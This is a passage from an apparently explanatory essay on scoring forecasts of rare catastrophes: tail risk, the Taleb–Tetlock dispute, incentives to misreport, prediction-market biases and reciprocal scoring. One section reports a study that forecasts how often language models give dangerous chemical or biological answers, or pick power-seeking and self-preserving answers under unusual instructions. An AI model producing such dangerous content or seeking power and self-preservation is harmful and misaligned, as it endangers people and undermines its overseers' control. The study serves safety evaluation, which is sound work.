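The alarmist does by far the worst overall but the best on the extremes. An outcome usually reaches the top 5% because its unpredictable part happened to be large, which nobody could have known. The top outcomes average about 2.1, while the ideal forecasts for them average about 0.7 and the alarmist's about 3.2. When outcomes in the simulation are much more predictable, the ideal forecaster does best on the extremes too. The dilemma is therefore worst in fields such as seismology and economics, where even the best forecasters know little.

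Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data when they compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. For growth in the current quarter, a model that let volatility change over time beat a simpler model with constant volatility over the whole period, with a log penalty of 0.83 against 1.04 (lower is better). On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model did better, with 1.63 against 2.02. When judged only on quarters of high inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

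Human forecasters show the same pattern. Lerch and colleagues cite a study by Denrell and Fang of economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*. The economists who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

For yes/no questions, the remedy is to keep the questions on which nothing happened. For quantities, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted proper scores. The forecaster states a whole distribution, which implies a probability that the outcome will exceed any given threshold. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds. A weighted version counts only the high thresholds, or gives them more weight, but it scores every occasion, whether or not an extreme outcome occurred. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster again had the best weighted score, at 0.018, against 0.019 for the uninformed forecaster and 0.575 for the alarmist.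 The weighted score also ranked the model with changing volatility above the simpler one again.

But weighting does not make a short record more informative. Neyman and Pearson proved that the most powerful way to decide between two fully specified distributions is to compare their likelihoods, which is what the ordinary log score does. In further simulations, weighted scores had no consistent advantage, and they became misleading at very high thresholds. When none of the 100 observations passed the threshold, the forecast that gave less probability to the region beyond it scored better, even if the other forecast was closer to the truth. So on a record with no catastrophes, lower forecasts score better whether or not they are more accurate.

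### What average scores can't detect

A longer record would not solve every problem. For many quantities, such as deaths in a pandemic, the most important question is how quickly probability falls as size grows. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a size x falls roughly like x^(−α), where α is called the tail index. If α is 1, doubling x halves that probability. The smaller α is, the more of the total harm comes from the largest events.

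Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no score can reward honest reporting when forecasters report only the tail index. Asking for the entire distribution and applying a proper score does not fix this, because for any true distribution, some forecasts with a much heavier tail have expected scores arbitrarily close to the best possible.

The proof works by mixing distributions. Suppose the true distribution of deaths has a thin tail, and one forecaster reports it exactly. A rival reports almost the same distribution, but with a one-in-a-million chance that deaths follow one with an infinite average. The rival's expected death toll is infinite. But the rival still gives every outcome at least 99.9999% of the probability that the correct forecaster gives it, so the rival's expected log penalty is worse by at most about a millionth. If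 the rival were right instead, we probably couldn't tell from the record until the one-in-a-million case occurred.

This result is narrower than the title suggests. It doesn't apply to yes/no questions with a fixed threshold, such as whether a pandemic will kill more than 10 million people by 2040. Proper scores also exist for forecasts of a high quantile, such as the death toll with only a 1% chance of being exceeded. The average loss in the worst 1% of cases, which financial regulators call expected shortfall, can be properly scored too if the forecaster also states the matching quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that people often want to know these quantities, and that the tail index is mainly a tool for estimating them. They add that even a valid score may vary so much that realistic samples are too small to be useful. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026)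 gives both warnings about AI models that predict whole distributions from tables of data.

### The argument between Taleb and Tetlock

Fat tails are also central to the criticism of superforecasting that Tetlock and colleagues were answering. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called it a "masquerade" to assess extreme risks through tournaments on yes/no questions. Their main objection is that a yes/no probability does not measure how bad the event would be.

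Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast because a fall, though unlikely, would be very large. Scoring only the forecast "up" would not show whether the trader makes money.

For a fat tail with α above 1, events that pass a high threshold have an average size of α/(α − 1) times the threshold. Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. If α is 3 for the first, its average death toll beyond the threshold is 1.5 million, so expected deaths from these disasters are 15,000. If α is 1.15 for the second, the average is 7.7 million and expected deaths are 77,000. A perfect yes/no forecaster would say 1% for both. For a thin-tailed quantity, the average beyond a high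 threshold is barely above the threshold, so a yes/no forecast leaves out much less information about expected size.

Taleb and his co-authors put α for pandemic deaths below 1, where the average is infinite. The world's population limits the number of deaths, so the real average is finite, but it still depends almost entirely on the few worst cases. They also argue that past averages are nearly useless for such variables. With α at about 1.13, a sample average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve. They would rather study the shape of the tail with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observations, and take precautions without waiting for a forecast. Another complaint about any track record of warnings is that a warning looks wrong if people act on it and avert the harm.

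Tetlock and colleagues replied that their programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with short-run questions, never to measure extreme risks. They compared dismissing it to dismissing an improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away. They also argued that better short-run forecasts could serve as early warnings. In their rough illustration, a superforecaster who catches half of all real threats raises a false alarm in 16% of cases with no threat, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. It is then up to policymakers to decide how many false alarms to accept.

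Those curves describe events with base rates of 10% to 90%. If the same skill carried over to threats with a 1% base rate, only about 3% of the superforecaster's alarms would be real, compared with 1.6% of the ordinary forecaster's. That would be a worthwhile gain, but nobody had shown that the skill carries over to events this rare.

Tetlock and colleagues' strongest point is that precaution requires estimating probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some alarms are frivolous, and someone has to decide which. If no one judged how likely the harms were, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to publish the results of the investment strategies he recommends for protection against market crashes.

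Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, called that challenge unscientific, because one trading record proves nothing about a mathematical claim. They also argued that under a fat tail, a small error in an event's probability can correspond to a huge error in its size. If the tail exponent α is 0.5, halving the probability quadruples the size of the matching event, whereas on a bell curve, halving it from 0.1% to 0.05% raises the size by only about 6%. They then asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision, and why such good forecasters were not rich.

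Tetlock and colleagues had used a different example, asking what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10% rather than 1%. Both examples make sense if, as in the earlier account of thresholds, a better forecast is valuable only when it changes what someone does. A rise from 1% to 10% crosses the threshold for many more precautions than a rise from 15% to 17%.

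Taleb is right that a single yes/no question is a poor measure of a fat-tailed risk. But an identity in the 2023 reply also suggests a partial remedy. Write P(x) for the probability that the harm exceeds x. Then the expected harm from events above a threshold K is:

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, over all sizes x above K

So a forecaster who gave the right probability for every higher threshold would also have given the expected harm. A tournament can't include a question for every threshold, but questions about 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion deaths recover much of what a single question leaves out. They don't help with the shortage of outcomes, which gets worse at each higher threshold. For human extinction, the objection about severity mostly disappears because everyone alive would die, but there are no past cases to score forecasts against.

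### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Some rare events can be produced on demand, which makes forecasts of them much easier to check. A company may test a language model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from the small test how the model would behave in wider use. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which developed the Claude models they tested.

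Their method uses the fact that a model can give different answers to the same request. It may refuse to explain how to make a poison gas almost every time and still have a small chance of explaining it. They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. For many outputs, they could calculate this number from the probabilities that the model assigns to words, without waiting for the bad answer to appear. A test with no failures can therefore still show how close the model came to failing.

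To make a forecast, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, which Taleb recommends, predicts that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer requests. For example, from a test of 1,000 requests, they can estimate the elicitation probability that only one request in 100,000 reaches.

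They then checked the forecasts against much larger sets of requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The baseline in this table fits a log-normal curve to all the test requests, not just the most dangerous ones. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1 means wrong by a factor of ten:

| What they forecast | Average error, straight-line method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
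| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a danger threshold (1,000 tested) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 tested) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the most dangerous request, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The share rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

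These are good results for predicting events that had not yet occurred, but the misses could be very large. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on a logarithmic average. Many of the true values were so small that even these misses amounted to few percentage points.

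Jones and colleagues also tested whether unusual instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The straight-line method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The average error rose to 14 points when no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it acts freely.

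The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues could check was about a thousandfold, much smaller than the step from a laboratory test to billions of real requests. The requests in the test also came from the same source as the ones they forecast. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when that happens.

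## When do forecasters gain by reporting something other than what they believe?

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters value a point equally whether or not the event happens. This condition often fails for catastrophes, which may kill the people who award the points or settle a question decades before it could resolve "no". Some people also want tournaments to penalise a missed catastrophe more heavily. One formula gives the forecaster's best report in all of these situations, but it doesn't cover incentives to beat rivals, influence policy or make money in a market.

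### How an unequal score tilts the report

Suppose the score counts w times as much when the event happens as when it does not. Call w the outcome weight. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes p and reports q then expects to pay:

wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression as q changes is 2[(1 − p)q − wp(1 − q)]. Setting it to zero gives the best report:

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

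The tilted report, wp / (wp + 1 − p), equals p only when w = 1 or the forecaster is already certain. The same formula holds for the log score and every other strictly proper rule. Dividing the weights wp and 1 − p by their sum makes them add up to 1, so they act as the beliefs of an ordinary forecaster who thinks the event has probability wp / (wp + 1 − p). Under a strictly proper rule, that forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting that probability. Adding a flat fee to the score doesn't change the best report, because the fee doesn't depend on what is reported.

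In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the tilt simply multiplies the odds by w. For rare events the best report is therefore roughly w times the belief, as long as the result is still small:

| Belief | w = 0.1 | w = 6.4 | w = 10 | w = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 6% | 9% | 21% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 25% | 34% | 58% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 42% | 53% | 74% |

### When nobody is left to pay

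If everyone dies, nobody collects a prize or suffers a penalty, so w = 0 and a forecaster's best report is a zero probability of extinction, whether they believe the chance is 0.1% or 90%. The log score's infinite penalty for a mistaken zero doesn't deter them, because no forecaster would be alive to receive it.

A disaster with survivors could have an outcome weight, w, between 0 and 1. For example, w would be 0.1 if there were only a 10% chance that the tournament would still exist afterwards, or if the prize money would be worth a tenth as much to someone looking for food. A forecaster who believes the disaster has a 5% chance would then do best to report about 0.5%.

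How much a forecaster gains by misreporting depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of a catastrophe is 1% and gives no weight to the score if it happens (w = 0). Compared with reporting zero, reporting 1% has an expected loss of 0.0001 under the Brier score and 0.01 under the log score. Tournament designers favour the log score because it responds to small probabilities, but it also creates a stronger incentive to report zero on extinction questions. Larger prizes don't help, because they increase the loss from honest reporting in proportion.

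An organiser who knew that w was 0.1 could cancel the tilt by multiplying the score by ten whenever the disaster happened. But no multiplier works when w is zero, as it is for extinction. To reward honest forecasts of extinction, the organiser has to score something observable beforehand, such as how well forecasters predict one another's answers, as in reciprocal scoring.

### When "yes" pays early

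A question about whether a catastrophe will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" as soon as it happens, but can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a question opens in 2026 on whether some disaster with survivors will occur by 2100. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, a disaster that does occur will come in 2063 on average, and a forecaster paid then gets the money 37 years before one paid for a "no". For someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, continuously compounded, the earlier payment is worth e^(0.05 × 37) ≈ 6.4 times as much. With w = 6.4, a forecaster who believes the disaster has a 1% chance does best to report about 6%.

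(The midpoint understates the effect. Averaging over all the possible dates gives a weight of about 10.7, because the earliest payments are worth so much more, and the best report becomes nearly 10%.)

Forecasters also discount at different rates. Using the midpoint again, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% would report 2% with a discount rate of 2%, and 29% with a discount rate of 10%. Two such forecasters would differ only in how much they value money late in the century, but readers would think they disagreed sharply about the risk.

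Organisers could hold back all payments until 2100. An equal delay multiplies the score by the same factor for both outcomes, so w = 1 and forecasters again do best by reporting what they believe. But at a 5% discount rate, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 2.5 cents in 2026, which gives forecasters little reason to work hard on the question. Paying interest on the late "no" payments would also remove the incentive to misreport, and would discourage effort less, provided the interest matched each forecaster's own discount rate.

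*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a highly ranked forecaster who noticed this incentive in a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. The forecaster said that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, whereas a "no" could come only in several years, when the points would probably no longer matter. A forecaster who gives no weight at all to the points from a "no" does best by reporting 100%.

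They also found this flaw in Good Judgment Open's scoring rule, which averaged each forecaster's Brier scores over time and multiplied the result by the share of the question's life for which the forecaster had a forecast in place. A question's life ended when it resolved, so if it resolved within a few days, the forecasts from those days determined the whole score. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and cannot happen after that, and the question resolves "no" after a year if it hasn't happened. The forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens and only 2/52 of it if not, so w = 26 and the best report is 74%.

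Sempere and Lawsen imagine the site asking, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, whether there would be a nuclear exchange in the next two years. They calculate that a forecaster who believed 1% on the first day could do best by reporting 99.86%. The correct figure is 88%, since the weight in the formula is 730, but that would still badly mislead a president. They also found a real question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's forecast started too high and fell in roughly the way the flaw would encourage. One question is weak evidence, and they doubt that anyone exploited the flaw deliberately. Forecasters might have learned to do it from their scores.

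The fix is to multiply the score by the share of the planned period that had passed when the question resolved, as Metaculus already did. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem to IARPA during the original tournaments, and that the other participants voted against correcting it. Good Judgment's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen's examples suggest that exploiting the flaw could have improved a team's score by 10% to 20%, too little to explain the Good Judgment Project's lead over rival teams.

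### Penalising missed catastrophes more

Some scholars want the score to penalize errors more heavily when the catastrophe happens, because missing a real threat is far worse than worrying about a false one. If the penalty is ten times as large in that case (w = 10), a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 9%.

Karger and colleagues would leave policymakers to weigh that difference in harm. They argue that if policymakers pay attention only to risks above, for example, 1%, researchers should teach them to take smaller numbers seriously rather than inflate forecasts to get their attention. They also think a skewed rule would confuse and exasperate forecasters, and would damage the whole field's credibility if people came to see its numbers as advocacy.

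The risk of double counting supports their view. In the earlier example, an official orders a precaution at any forecast above 0.3%, because a missed disaster is about 330 times as bad as a false alarm. If forecasters respond to a weight of 10, they will report 0.3% when they believe the risk is only 0.03%. The official will then act at a tenth of the intended threshold, because the weight and the threshold both include the extra concern for disasters.

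A reader who knew the weight could undo the tilt by dividing the reported odds by ten, but only if every forecaster responded fully to the incentive. If someone ignored it and reported their true belief of 1%, the reader would wrongly adjust that to about 0.1%, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone who has tilted their report. A skewed rule is best used to correct reports when organisers already know that something is pulling them the other way, as with the tenfold multiplier for a disaster that few tournaments would survive.

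### Asymmetric rules that stay proper

A scoring rule can treat misses and false alarms differently without rewarding dishonesty. *Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) develops a family of such rules. Under the usual scoring rules, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects the worst score on events with a probability of one half. Winkler's rules can put the worst expected score at another probability, such as the base rate of a rare event, which makes scores easier to compare across situations. Winkler tried one of these rules on a large set of US National Weather Service rain forecasts.

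These rules avoid the tilt because they change both penalties together. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, give the general recipe, which uses the weights on decision thresholds that appeared earlier:

Penalty if the event happens = ∫ (1 − t) × weight(t) dt, over thresholds from q to 1

Penalty if it does not = ∫ t × weight(t) dt, over thresholds from 0 to q

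Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability q. Reporting slightly more than q lowers the penalty by (1 − q) × weight(q) if the event happens and raises it by q × weight(q) if it does not. The expected decrease and increase are equal, so the forecaster has no reason to move away from q, however uneven the weights are. Multiplying only one of the penalties by w makes the two unequal, which gives the forecaster a reason to report something other than q.

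For example, let the weight be 12(1 − t)², which emphasises low thresholds. The penalty is then 3(1 − q)⁴ if the event happens and 6q² − 8q³ + 3q⁴ if it does not. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives a penalty of 3, while one who says 100% and is wrong receives a penalty of 1. Under this rule, someone who believes 1% still does best to report 1%. Tripling the Brier penalty whenever the event happens gives the same penalties for these two errors, but someone who believes 1% would then do best to report 2.9%.

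People who want a tournament to focus on missed catastrophes can choose such weights, and forecasters will still score best by reporting what they believe. The choice of rule does affect who wins. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten forecasters who answered the same 21 yes/no questions about world events. The rank correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The forecaster who came first under one asymmetric rule was sixth under the Brier score. The sample is too small to show how often this would happen, but organisers shouldn't pick a rule after seeing the results.

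If one of these rules puts nearly all its weight around one threshold, it is proper in theory but gives almost the same score to very different forecasts away from that threshold. Merkle and Steyvers describe a rule focused on thresholds near 25% that barely distinguishes a forecaster who always says 50% from one who always says 85%.

### Prizes for rank

Most tournaments reward the top-ranked forecasters rather than rewarding everyone in proportion to their score. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, even if the scoring rule is proper. As a result, forecasters with well-calibrated beliefs can look overconfident.

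*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two competing forecasters. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. If that forecaster instead reports slightly more than 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

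For catastrophes, this kind of two-person contest usually pushes forecasts towards zero. Someone who believes 2% and faces a rival reporting 1% expects to win only 2% of the time by being honest, but 98% of the time by reporting just below the rival. In a larger contest, though, exaggerating the risk can improve the chance of winning. Suppose 99 of 100 contestants report 0% and a random draw decides ties. If the last contestant believes 2%, also reporting 0% gives them about a 1% chance of the prize, while reporting 100% gives them a 2% chance, because they would win outright if the catastrophe happened.

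Real contestants reason this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning. The winner divided the probability of being right by the number of competitors likely to make similar predictions. Witkowski and colleagues describe how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science competition site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He built one model of the games and another of what rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

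The incentive to misreport is strongest when there are few questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knew the true odds and competed against 30 less accurate rivals on five questions about quantities. Answering honestly, this forecaster reached the top three only 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The gain from distorting a single answer mostly disappeared with about ten questions.

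A larger number of questions does not help if they all depend on one hidden event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a long series of coins that are either all biased two to one towards heads or all biased two to one towards tails, with equal probability. The honest forecast for each coin is 50%. One rival bets on heads throughout and another on tails. These are their average log scores per coin (closer to zero is better):

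| Forecaster | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 67% heads | −0.64 | −0.87 |
| Always says 33% heads | −0.87 | −0.64 |
| Honest, says 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score across both possibilities but almost never wins. Questions about AI catastrophe could easily have this structure, since the speed of AI progress affects so many of the answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that benchmarks for AI forecasters have the same weakness, so the top-ranked model may be the one whose overconfident guess about an event that affects many questions happened to be right.

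Prizes based on rank also discourage people from sharing information. Very few people took part in the first round of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, and the organisers then required every participant to publish at least three comments in later rounds. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time because sharing did not benefit them.

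Exaggeration harms the crowd's forecast less than the individual ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and others in which, under a common model of shared and private information, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Averages tend not to be extreme enough, and exaggeration partly corrects this. But better ways of combining forecasts can make the same correction to honest reports, while letting readers see what each expert believes.

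Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty strictly best unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), each forecaster's chance of the prize is:

(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

These chances always add up to 1, and each forecaster maximises their own chance by maximising their expected score, so they have a reason to be honest. But when events are rare, the lottery, like the Brier score, gives them hardly any reason to be accurate. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 0.1%, and nothing happens, their chances of winning are 49.995% and 50.005%.

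A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, it almost always picks the best forecaster. However, it guarantees honest reporting only if learning the answer to one question would not change forecasters' beliefs about the others, which is rarely true of global catastrophes.

### Reputation and advocacy

Forecasters have reasons to misreport their beliefs even when there is no prize. A reputation for having foreseen a disaster can be worth more than any tournament prize. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who enter several competitions can take big risks in all of them and publicise only their good results. Other forecasters may report a lower probability than they believe because they fear looking like cranks.

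Advocates may misreport their beliefs to influence what readers do. Karger and colleagues hypothesize that people who see extinction threats as imminent will be the most willing to report inflated estimates of them, insist that those estimates are sincere, and support skewed scoring rules. People who want to avoid regulation have an incentive to report estimates that are too low, and a tournament may attract both groups.

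Small probabilities are especially easy to distort because the Brier score penalizes small distortions so lightly. Suppose a forecaster has a very mild preference for a higher published probability, and would give up 0.0002 of a Brier point for each percentage point it rises. Reporting q instead of the believed probability p adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier loss, so the forecaster's best report is one percentage point above their belief. A forecaster who believes 1% would report 2%, and one with an equally mild preference for a low number would report zero.

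This distortion is much smaller under the log score. After adjusting for the log score's larger units, a forecaster with the same preference who believes 1% would report only about 1.04%. This is a good argument for using log-based rules in tournaments on existential risk, provided forecasters would survive the event in question and could still be penalized.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

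A forecast can also affect whether the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an Ebola outbreak, where different forecasts may lead to different responses and different numbers of deaths, so the forecast that saves the most lives might not be the most accurate one.

Sometimes no forecast can be both honest and accurate. Suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of occurring, but if the published forecast is above 5%, the government will take precautions that cut the risk to 1%. A forecast of 10% then lowers the risk to 1%, while a forecast of 1% leaves it at 10%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by reporting a number just over 5%, which is enough to trigger the precautions. The expected penalty is 0.012, compared with 0.018 for reporting 10% and 0.098 for reporting 1%.

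That happens to be good for the public, because the precautions make the outcome more predictable. But a forecaster could also gain by making a disaster more certain. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) cites work showing that a market can give participants who have influence over an event a reason to manipulate it. The price may still be an accurate probability, but the market has changed that probability. This is one reason to be careful about offering large rewards to anyone who correctly predicts an attack or an engineered pandemic.

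One remedy is to ask for two conditional forecasts, the chance of disaster with the policy and the chance without it. Karger and colleagues propose subtracting the first from the second to measure how much risk the policy removes. In the pandemic example, the forecaster can truthfully report 10% without precautions and 1% with them, and the government can see that the precautions would lower the risk by nine percentage points. But only one of the two conditions will come true, so the other forecast can't be scored. A forecaster who wants the precautions can therefore exaggerate the danger of doing without them, knowing that this forecast won't be scored if the government takes the advice.

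### Market prices for remote events

Prediction markets use money in place of a scoring rule, and their prices can stay well above the probabilities of very unlikely events. In 2025 Polymarket offered a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), traders placed about $3.3 million on it, mostly on "No". A 5.5% return over a full year corresponds to a price of 94.8 cents for a "No" contract that pays a dollar, and so about 5 cents for "Yes". That price implies a probability of about 5%, which is higher than almost anyone would give the event.

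The main explanation is that betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small profit. An equal delay for "yes" and "no" did not bias forecasts under a scoring rule, but it can bias market prices, because traders pay in advance and the two sides pay different amounts. When the price of "yes" is 1 cent, someone betting on the event ties up 1 cent, while someone betting against it ties up 99 cents.

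In Page and Clemen's model, traders need to expect b dollars at settlement for each dollar they commit now. If the price of "Yes" is c, a trader who is certain of "no" pays 1 − c for a contract that will return exactly 1. The trade is worthwhile only if:

c > 1 − 1/b

At 5% a year, b is 1.05 for a one-year contract, so even a trader certain that the event won't happen will not bet against it while "Yes" costs less than 4.8 cents. For a ten-year contract, the limit is 39 cents. Prices won't necessarily rise to these limits, because someone has to want to buy "Yes", but below them even the best-informed sceptics have no reason to push the price down.

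Some traders in prediction markets may buy "Yes" on an event they don't expect to happen. Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, discusses the idea that they are betting on other traders' future need for cash. Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* credits this theory to the Polymarket trader Jesse Richardson. People who hold "No" may want to sell early to free up money for other bets, which raises the price of "Yes". On the day of the 2024 US presidential election, the price of "Yes" on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky rose from 0.3 to about 1.5 cents because traders needed money for other election bets. People who had bought at 0.3 cents could then sell for about five times what they paid, even though Neyman puts the true probability of her winning the state at 0.1%.

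The evidence on the usual size of the distortion is mixed. Page and Clemen examined more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets and found that prices were reasonably well calibrated close to the deadline, but unlikely events were overpriced when the deadline was far away. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, though the margin of error includes zero. At that rate of loss, a typical 5-cent contract would have about a 4% chance of paying out, which is a fairly mild bias.

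The result also depends on how the trades are grouped. Weighting each contract equally gives a 6.3% loss on cheap purchases. Combining contracts on the same broader event, such as all the candidates in one election, and then weighting each event equally gives a 4.1% gain. If locked-up money were the whole explanation, losses should have been smaller in markets where traders could use the same collateral to bet against several outcomes, but they were not.

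Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket since September 2025. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested the effect of interest with language models as traders, because too few long-dated markets had resolved since the change. Without interest, moving the deadline from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, far less than the roughly 6 points an earlier theory predicts. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

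These numbers are encouraging for ordinary questions, although simulated traders may be more rational than people. They are less encouraging for catastrophes, because if the same bias of 0.72 percentage points applied to an event with a 0.1% chance, the price would be about eight times the true probability.

Prices in extinction markets can be too low as well as too high. A "Yes" contract on human extinction can never pay out to anyone, so people who fear extinction have no reason to buy it. Locked-up capital, meanwhile, can keep the price above the true probability of a remote event. A price of 2 cents in such a market is therefore compatible with almost any belief about the risk.

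### Bets on doom paid up front

A pessimist can gain from a bet on the end of the world if the sceptic pays first. The pessimist then repays a larger sum on an agreed date if the world still exists. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 on these terms. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

Such a bet is really a loan. Let the pessimist receive A now and owe B after T years, and let r be the pessimist's discount rate. The expected cost of repayment, in today's money, is (1 − p) × B × e^(−rT), so the bet is attractive if:

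p > 1 − (A/B) × e^(rT)

In one such bet, a pessimist receives $100 now and pays back $200 in 13 years if doom hasn't occurred. A pessimist with a discount rate of 2% above inflation should accept only if they put the chance of doom above 35%. With a rate of 5%, the threshold drops to 4%. Nobody can therefore infer a pessimist's belief from the bet without knowing their discount rate.

This makes the method useless for small risks. A 0.1% chance of extinction over ten years justifies extra interest of about 0.01% a year, which is tiny compared with ordinary differences in the interest rates people charge. The sceptic also has to allow for the pessimist dying, going bankrupt or refusing to pay, any of which could easily be more likely than the catastrophe.

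In an up-front bet, the pessimist benefits from the money only by spending it before the world ends, and has no reason to accept the bet if a bank offers a cheaper loan. Stakes between individuals also tend to be small enough that publicity may matter more than the money. Such a bet can therefore show that two people take a large disagreement seriously, but it can't show whether someone's probability is 0.1% or 1%.

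## Can forecasts be scored without waiting for the outcome?

Organisers can give forecasters of catastrophe earlier feedback in two ways. They can compare each forecast with other people's forecasts, which gives a score within days, or ask about earlier events that would show whether the danger is growing, which gives one within years. It is much harder to show that forecasters who score well by either method are also accurate about the catastrophe itself.

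### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring pays skilled forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group:

1. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Everyone answers the same question, such as the chance that an engineered pandemic kills 100 million people by 2050, and tries to match the other group's median.
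3. A few days later the organiser works out both medians. The closer a forecast is to the other group's median, the more the forecaster earns.

This method scores forecasts against a median forecast, so forecasters can be paid before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen. It also solves the shortage of outcomes, because every question gives a median to score against, even if that median is only 0.3%. A hundred questions about rare events therefore give a hundred results. The method can also score forecasts on questions that never resolve, such as how many lives an untried policy would save.

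The usual payment depends on the squared distance between the two forecasts, so, like the Brier score, it barely distinguishes one small probability from another. An organiser could instead use the distance between the forecasts' logarithms, because the target is a probability above zero rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

### Why honest effort is supposed to win

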